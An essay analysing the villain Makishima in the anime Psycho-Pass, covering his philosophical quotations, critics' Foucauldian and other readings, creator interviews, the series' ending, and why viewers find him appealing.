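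Rikako draws a fuller argument from Kierkegaard. In episode 7 she says, "If you can't know despair, you can't know hope." In *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), Kierkegaard argued that people can be in despair without noticing it, and that many contented people are. This is a serious objection to a government that measures how calm its citizens feel, and it would strengthen what Makishima says about living corpses. But Kierkegaard hoped despair would lead people to faith, and Holcombe notes that Rikako leaves out the Christianity.

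Ekens describes Makishima reading the Bible's Parable of the Sower near the end, before his last confrontation with Kogami. In the parable, most of the sower's seed dies, but the seed that survives yields far more than he sowed. Ekens sees Makishima as a kind of sower because his actions awaken Akane. Makishima may well have chosen the parable because it is an odd text for a man about to ruin a harvest.

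### Foucault at Saiga's table

Michel Foucault, the French philosopher whom academic critics of the series cite most readily, comes up in episode 19. Kogami visits Saiga, who explains Sibyl with quotations from the sociologist Max Weber. Saiga then asks him to imagine Makishima at dinner with them and guess what he would say. Kogami thinks he would answer with Foucault or with Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian. The imagined Makishima brings up Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* and the panopticon, Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can watch every prisoner. Viewers see Makishima speaking, but the words are Kogami's guess.

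The panopticon only partly matches Sibyl. Bentham's prisoners behave well all the time because they cannot tell when a guard is looking. Sibyl's citizens know they are always being scanned, and good behaviour won't protect them if their stress rises.

In *Emancipation in postmodernity*, Nakamura (2017) finds a better match in Foucault's later work on security. She starts with a rival view from the international relations theorist Ken Booth, who holds that security and emancipation are the same thing because people are secure when war, poverty or oppression no longer stops them from doing what they would freely choose. Foucault thought that modern governments provide security by managing the health, habits and risks of whole populations, an approach he called governmentality. Such a government shapes what people are likely to choose, so it depends on them continuing to make choices.

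Nakamura's best example is Akane's morning routine. Her holographic assistant, Candy, announces the colour of her Hue, counts her calories, forecasts the city's stress level and recommends a supplement. Nobody has ordered Akane to do anything. Control is more obvious in the isolation facility where the musician Yayoi Kunizuka, later an Enforcer, lives in episode 12. If an inmate's reading worsens, sedative gas fills the padded cell. Inmates who keep their readings steady are left alone in their rooms, so they learn to supervise themselves.

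This explains better than Makishima does how people come to give up their own judgment. Each piece of help is worth having when it is offered, so people can accept it without being stupid or cowardly. It also makes his remedy look doubtful, because people who have learned to run their lives by a reading will not lose the habit when the grain fails. Nakamura goes further and concludes that whenever people think they have gained freedom and security, they have entered another form of control. She writes that the series "confirms" Foucault's idea. The series makes the idea easy to picture, but it can't confirm it, because its writers made Sibyl work this way.

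### Two readers

The quotations don't strengthen Makishima's argument that only will gives a life value. He lacks a reason for this claim, and none of the quotations provides one. Philip K. Dick helps him describe his society, but most of the other quotations are decorative.

Makishima's reading still has some value as an example, because a man who reads old books for pleasure shows his neighbours something they could be doing. Sanchez notes that Sibyl keeps confined latent criminals from creative and intellectual work, which it considers risky for their Psycho-Pass.

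Kogami is a reader too. He has copies of Conrad and Proust, which Hamrouni overlooks in saying that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the only book physically present in the show. Kogami knows Makishima's library well enough to predict what Makishima would take from it, which helps him as a detective and gives Makishima the company he has lacked. Lost in Anime suspected as early as episode 8 that Makishima had let Kogami overhear his conversation with Rikako as a lure.

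Ekens compares Kogami and Makishima to Marlow and Kurtz in *Heart of Darkness*. Marlow travels up the Congo to find Kurtz, an ivory trader who has set himself up as a god, and grows closer to him on the way. The comparison is Ekens's own, but the series supports it better than most by showing Kogami reading the novel soon after he first meets Makishima. However, Kurtz dies of illness, and Marlow, unlike Kogami, never has to decide whether to shoot him.

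Having read the same books as Makishima does not help Kogami refute him. Akane refutes him best, in the imagined conversation of episode 20, without relying on any author.

### Western books in a Japanese series

SF Encyclopedia lists twelve writers whose names the show drops, and only one of them, the poet and playwright Shuji Terayama, is Japanese. Holcombe presents a disagreement over what critics should make of this. Mark A. Wood warns that interpreting the series through Western theory "risks ignoring some of the show's cultural specificities". Sanchez thinks that its heavy use of Western philosophical texts justifies reading it in their light. (Holcombe quotes her as writing "mostly European", but her phrase is "mostly Western".)

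Wood and Sanchez are closer than this makes them sound. Wood relies on Cheney-Lippold's "measurable type", which is not a Japanese idea, and Sanchez spends several pages on how Japan has treated disabled people. She mentions the government's 1951 calculation that mental illness cost the country ¥100 billion a year, its subsidies to hospitals that took in mentally ill patients, and a man's murder of 19 people in a home for the disabled in 2016. That history, which Foucault doesn't cover, bears directly on Sibyl's isolation cells.

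Wood's warning is still useful because Japan has one of the lowest homicide rates in the world. A Japanese audience may see Sibyl's safe streets as an exaggerated version of its own, while viewers elsewhere see a fantasy. Candy, the jellyfish, also looks different in a Japanese context. Nakamura draws on Sharon Kinsella's study of Japanese cute goods, which found that cuteness can hide the dirty image of a business such as gambling. Candy does the same for surveillance by making a daily inspection feel like affection.

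Western theory is a reasonable guide to what the characters mean when they quote Western books, but it explains less about why their country looks as it does. Nearly everything Makishima is known to read comes from abroad, which suits him in particular because Sibyl's Japan has shut itself off from the rest of the world.

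## Whether Makishima speaks for the show

Makishima quotes so many books that he is easy to mistake for Urobuchi's spokesman. Urobuchi might share Makishima's opinions, the plot might prove him right, or viewers might find him convincing, but none of these implies the others.

### What Urobuchi and Shiotani have said

In 2012 Urobuchi denied that he was attacking a controlled society. In Nakamura's translation, he said the series was about a world "where people are saved by the control and become happy". He added that such a world produces distortions, which give his old-fashioned detectives their role. Motohiro similarly described a world where everyone is governed by numbers and the control feels pleasant. Writers with a new show to promote often play down its politics, so the denial shouldn't carry too much weight. Urobuchi's description also doesn't flatly contradict Makishima, who never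 denies that people under Sibyl are happy, though he would hardly say that Sibyl had saved them.

Urobuchi comes closer to Makishima's view in another remark, which the anime historian Jonathan Clements quotes in a 2016 magazine article. Urobuchi says that intelligent people do not fit in under Sibyl. Citizens don't think knowledge makes anyone happy, so people who devote themselves to it become criminals or drop-outs. He calls the result a utopia where people become happy "by putting a lid on knowledge". His description fits Saiga and Kogami well, but it hardly fits Akane, who had top grades and her pick of the ministries.

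Makishima complains that people lack will, which is different from Urobuchi's complaint that they lack knowledge. The two complaints overlap, because people who don't know how Sibyl works can't properly decide whether to obey it, but the complaints call for different remedies. Someone who wanted to fix the lack of knowledge could start by telling people the truth. Makishima learns in episode 17 what Sibyl is made of, but he tries to destroy the country's oats instead of telling the public.

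In *Gen Urobuchi*, a 2014 interview for Anime News Network, Heidi Kemps asked the writer how Makishima would feel about the modern world. Urobuchi thought he could find happiness and freedom in it, explaining that Makishima felt so out of place because fear was one of the main themes of the series. If Urobuchi is right, Makishima objects to Sibyl and not to human society in general. That would make him an awkward mouthpiece for criticism of the viewers' own world, although Urobuchi did say that the two worlds have many problems in common. His prediction is also open to doubt, because ordinary police don't need a Crime Coefficient to fire a gun and would leave Makishima much less freedom if he went on killing. Presumably, though, Urobuchi meant that Makishima would never have started killing in the modern world.

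Urobuchi also told Kemps that good and evil need to be evenly matched, so that either could win. He finds characters with opposing ideologies easier to write, and he joked that when he sees a spirit of justice he wants to destroy it. A writer who works like this will give a murderer good arguments whether he believes them or not. The blog Lost in Anime suggests that Urobuchi has his characters argue his own conflicted ideas with one another, which spares him from taking a position. Its examples include Makishima's talks with Senguji and Kogami's with Saiga. This is a guess about what Urobuchi thinks, but it fits what he says about his method.

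One answer in the interview does sound like Makishima. Kemps asked Urobuchi what power would be his own forbidden fruit, and Urobuchi chose the power to trust in his own convictions. He said he always works with other people, and outside influences make him doubt his ideas. Makishima trusts his convictions completely and cuts Yuki's throat without any doubt. Urobuchi may have envied that confidence without agreeing with him.

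Shiotani is warmer toward Makishima. *Naoyoshi Shiotani Interview* (Osmond, 2016) reports that the model for Makishima was Heath Ledger's Joker in *The Dark Knight* (2008). Shiotani said the Joker is weird and removed from everyone around him, but a listener starts to think, "He's actually not wrong." The comparison is Shiotani's, though people sometimes credit it to Urobuchi. It also extends further than he took it, to the experiments both characters run. Ledger's Joker puts explosives on two ferries, gives each group of passengers the other's detonator and waits for a massacre, but the passengers refuse. Makishima's helmets are a similar experiment, but they do lead to murders.

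In Otaku News' *An interview with Psycho-Pass Director Naoyoshi Shiotani* (2016), a fan dressed as Makishima asked Shiotani which character he found most relatable. Shiotani said he really liked Makishima. He explained that people in this society let computers decide even what they will eat, while the criminals believe people should think for themselves, which makes them "more human in a way than even the police". He had said at an event in April 2013 that he began on the side of the police and came to sympathise with Makishima, so his answer wasn't only politeness to the fan. But his description is too generous to the criminals as a group. Senguji, for example, is a rich man who has done very well under Sibyl and hunts people because he enjoys it. Shiotani's favourite character is Ginoza, who starts badly and gets better, and whom he dotes on like a parent.

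Shiotani also told Otaku News that the setting made a police story hard to plot, because the story needs crimes but nobody in this city can walk down the street while thinking bad thoughts. The production team spent a lot of time looking for loopholes that would let a criminal hide his mind. Makishima's immunity solved that problem, whatever else it came to mean.

Even if Urobuchi explained what he intended, that wouldn't settle what the series means, since Fukami wrote much of it with him. But Shiotani told Osmond that Urobuchi knows the start and the goal of a story and lets his mood decide the middle. If so, his intentions should be easiest to find in the ending.

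### What the ending settles

By the last episode the plot has confirmed much of what Makishima says about Sibyl. It cannot measure everyone, it lies about what it is, and it kills people who find out. He never manages to destroy it, so the plot leaves open whether doing so would give people back their worth, as he claims.

Hamrouni describes Makishima's plan to sabotage Japan's food supply. An automated system managed by Sibyl grows the hyper-oats that feed the country and uses a virus to protect them. Makishima means to reprogram the virus to attack the crop instead. Japan would then have to import food, and Sibyl could no longer claim to run a self-sufficient country. The police cut the power to the factory before he can finish. In episode 21, one of his bombs kills Masaoka in front of Masaoka's son, Ginoza.

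Nobody learns whether citizens would have recovered their will once the food ran out, but it seems unlikely. Hungry people tend to want a government more, and many would have accepted any system that could feed them. Makishima had already shown the country what life was like without reliable scanners by handing out the helmets. According to Sanchez, Sibyl points this out to Akane when it argues for its own survival. His riots gave Sibyl one of its best arguments, and Akane accepts it. Nakamura quotes her admitting in the last episode that the current society cannot hold without Sibyl.

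But she doesn't accept that Sibyl is the law. While they are hunting Makishima, Kogami asks her why she insists on obeying a law that can neither judge a criminal nor protect people. She answers, "The law doesn't protect people. People protect the law." In her view, the law is the accumulated feeling of everyone who has hated evil and looked for a right way to live, and it lasts only as long as people refuse to give up on it. Kogami replies that if everyone felt that way, Sibyl would probably disappear.

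Under Akane's idea of law, citizens are responsible for justice and can't leave it to the Sibyl System, which is something Makishima wants. They must also restrain themselves when the law fails, which he would never do.

Akane's position has a practical weakness. If she had lawfully arrested Makishima, he would have gone to Sibyl, which wanted his brain. Sibyl could have made a murderer one of the country's judges, or at least kept his brain. Kogami prevents that by shooting him with an ordinary revolver. So there is a better case for the shooting than Kogami makes himself, since he is mostly after revenge. Akane can answer that people who drop the law whenever it fails them will have nothing to rebuild with when Sibyl is gone. That is a good answer about the long run, but it leaves open what she should have done with Makishima that afternoon.

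Makishima gets the kind of death he asked for. He had told Akane that only someone who freely chose to become a murderer could judge him, and Kogami makes that choice. Before the shot, Makishima asks whether Kogami will find a replacement for him, and Kogami says no. The question is odd because Makishima has just been thinking that any relationship can be replaced, and he seems to hope that this one can't.

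Holcombe argues that viewers are not supposed to admire Makishima, because he dies painfully after bullet wounds and a long chase. She concludes that *Psycho-Pass* supports horror in art as a way to make people think but condemns real violence. The conclusion is plausible, but a character's fate is poor evidence for it. Yuki, Kagari and Masaoka also die badly, and by the same reasoning the series would favour Sibyl, which survives despite having killed far more people than Makishima. The time Urobuchi gives to Yuki after her death, when Akane imagines the conversation they never had, is better evidence. It suggests that he did not want viewers to accept her murder for the sake of a lesson.

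Akane's last exchange with Sibyl leaves the matter open. She warns it not to underestimate people and says that someone will come one day to turn off the power, but she has no date or plan. Sibyl, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki, asks her to keep fighting so that it can evolve, and then a new young Inspector arrives. Sanchez observes that the hero of a dystopia usually brings the system down or dies as its victim, while Akane stays on to test it. Sanchez also sees the danger in this, because Sibyl enjoys her anger and regards her as the next deviant to absorb.

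### Whether Akane is any better

Critics who sympathise with Makishima's complaint tend to be hard on Akane. Sanchez says that in protecting this society's happiness, Akane is protecting the comfortable life she has always known. People in isolation cells and the homeless in the ruined districts get nothing from it. Akane could reply that the collapse of the state would hurt the poorest people most, and she would probably be right. But in the first season she makes Sibyl promise to spare Kogami and asks for nothing for the other latent criminals.

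Hamrouni goes further and compares Akane to O'Brien in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, calling her a loyal functionary who tells herself she serves the public good. Hamrouni argues that Akane sacrifices Yuki to the system and feels compassion only for people in her own circle. Neither charge fits, because Akane did shoot at Makishima, though badly, and she stunned a colleague to protect Shimazu, a stranger.

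Anime Feminist holds Akane partly responsible for keeping Sibyl in power but grants that Sibyl would never let her leave the police alive with what she knows. The article suggests that the police could have dismantled Sibyl themselves, with less bloodshed than Makishima caused. It is hard to see how they could have, since most officers don't know what Sibyl is and Kagari died within minutes of finding out.

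The sequels partly support both Makishima and Akane. In the second season, with Tow Ubukata as the new main writer, Akane and Kamui bring Sibyl to judge itself, and it destroys some of its own members. Anime Feminist notes that Sibyl acts only when it is under direct threat, which supports Makishima's view that argument alone won't change it. But Akane could make the threat effective because she had stayed. In the 2015 film, which Urobuchi and Fukami wrote, Sibyl operates experimentally in a South-East Asian state. Akane challenges it to respect democracy there, and in Sanchez's account it ends up using democracy to justify its rule. That outcome undermines Akane's hopes, but it is also a problem for Makishima, who has to explain why people's choice to vote for Sibyl isn't an act of will. He could say that they don't know what they are voting for, which returns to Urobuchi's lid on knowledge.

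### Hero, monster or warning

Hamrouni calls Makishima a criminal for the good of society, arguing that a violent system can be overthrown only through violence and that a society that treats people badly breeds its own criminals. Hamrouni adds the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that crime helps morality and law to develop. The claim about violence would be stronger if Makishima, who knew the country's biggest secret, had tried anything else.

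Unlike Raskolnikov, Makishima never justifies murder by the good it might do. He kills Yuki to see what Akane will do, and he doesn't pretend that Yuki's death will save anyone. Raskolnikov reasons that a thousand good deeds would cancel out the murder of one harmful old pawnbroker, and Sibyl tells Akane much the same about its members' old crimes. Raskolnikov's reasoning is therefore closer to Sibyl's than to Makishima's. Raskolnikov also breaks down afterwards, whereas Makishima's reading drops to zero.

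Hamrouni's other comparison is with the "culture hero", an ethnologist's term for a mythical figure who brings people a new tool or skill and often suffers for it. Prometheus stole fire for humans, and Osiris taught the Egyptians to farm. Makishima's gift is the helmet. Unlike fire, it can't work for everyone, because each wearer has to copy a healthy reading from someone nearby who isn't wearing one. It can therefore free only some people, at the expense of the rest. Osiris fits Makishima even less well, since Makishima tries to destroy a harvest. Hamrouni also expects the system to get rid of its hero, but Sibyl wanted to keep him.

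Sanchez describes Makishima as one of two monsters, using a distinction from Foucault's lectures on abnormality. Foucault's despot puts himself above the law, and his rebel breaks the pact that holds society together. Foucault associated the despot with incest, because the despot keeps power in the family, and the rebel with cannibalism. Makishima, who uses other people up, is the rebel. Sibyl is the despot. It puts itself above the law when it overrides the Dominator's own rules to kill Kagari, and it resembles an incestuous family because it recruits only people like itself.

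Sanchez's pairing, unlike the heroic reading, explains how viewers can turn against both Makishima and Sibyl. When Makishima holds a razor to Yuki's throat, she says, viewers find themselves praying for the Dominator to work. Five episodes later, when Kagari dies, they have good reason to want Sibyl gone. These reactions are consistent if neither side deserves to win.

Still, calling Makishima and Sibyl mirror images makes them sound more equal than they are. Makishima ruins dozens of lives, while Sibyl routinely locks up children. Anime Feminist usefully distinguishes criminals, who can be cruel, from prisons, which always are. Sibyl also controls what its citizens are allowed to know, so it can hide from judgment in a way no single murderer can.

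Anime Feminist nevertheless concludes that Makishima and Sibyl are "one and the same", because he uses killers much as Sibyl uses Enforcers, and both leave other people to carry the guilt. That is right about the early episodes, though he kills Yuki himself. The article also calls him a hypocrite for quoting Foucault against Sibyl while ignoring the deaths he is responsible for. This charge fails because Kogami made up the speech in which Makishima quotes Foucault.

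Makishima can also serve as a warning. Hamrouni, who also draws on Cheney-Lippold, reads the scene with Yuki as a warning against letting data replace an officer's own judgment of who is a criminal. A less charismatic murderer with the same readings would make this point equally well, so it hardly matters here whether Makishima is admirable. Clements places the series in the tradition of science fiction that asks what will happen if present trends continue, in this case the use of big data to control citizens. He also connects it with Japanese complaints that school examinations squeeze out original thought. Reading the series as a warning fits poorly with Urobuchi's statement that he was not criticising a controlled society, but viewers can take a warning from a story whose writer didn't intend one.

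### Why viewers like him

Many viewers took to Makishima early. When the helmet killings began in episode 14, Lost in Anime's reviewer wrote that Makishima had always seemed more a revolutionary than a crazed psychopath, though he appeared to feel no mercy or remorse. Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Cast Members Share the Inside Scoop at Commemorative Event for “Psycho-Pass”* reports a conversation among the actors at about the same time. Takahiro Sakurai, who voices Makishima in Japanese, said that people could understand and sympathise with him, but that he was scary because nobody could tell what he was thinking. Kana Hanazawa, who voices Akane, wished Akane had shot him.

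Jacob Chapman, reviewing the season for Anime News Network in 2014, thought that audiences could accept Makishima's values despite his cruel methods, which is probably the main reason for his appeal. But most viewers already choose their own jobs and partners, so they give up nothing by agreeing that people should. Makishima's opinions about choice sound radical only in Sibyl's Japan, which may be why Urobuchi thought he could be happy outside it. He kills for a more unusual opinion, that people who don't choose are livestock, and people who praise his values rarely include that one.

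Bamboo Dong, writing for the same site three days after the finale, had mixed feelings about the attempt to humanise Makishima. The early episodes present him as an aberration, and Dong was not convinced when the later ones presented him as a person much like Kogami. She has a point about the timing. The series never shows Makishima's childhood, and most of what viewers hear about his loneliness comes from Kogami, who is guessing. Sakurai, however, found signs of humanity in how Makishima takes Choe's death, and the production team considered adding a scene to episode 20 in which he would talk to Choe.

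Shiotani intended Makishima to resemble Kogami. He told Otaku News that the two men think in the same way but make different choices, like someone who finds a pound coin and can either hand it in or keep it. He dressed one in white and the other in black, and their given names refer to opposite parts of the day: Shogo to the hours after noon, Shinya to the hours after midnight. In the last episode, Kogami also chooses murder. This makes the two men less different than their costumes suggest, though Kogami still differs from Makishima in having one victim and a reason.

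Gabriella Ekens, who traced the show's literary references, calls Makishima her favourite anime villain and one of Urobuchi's best-written characters. Fans like him too. In a poll for Noitamina, the late-night slot in which Fuji TV showed the series, voters picked him as the best of Sakurai's characters and put him second in a category called Mister Noitamina. His murders didn't put these voters off, but the poll doesn't show why they liked him, and the first category only compared him with Sakurai's other roles. They may have voted for his voice, his looks or his interest in books without agreeing with him about free will.
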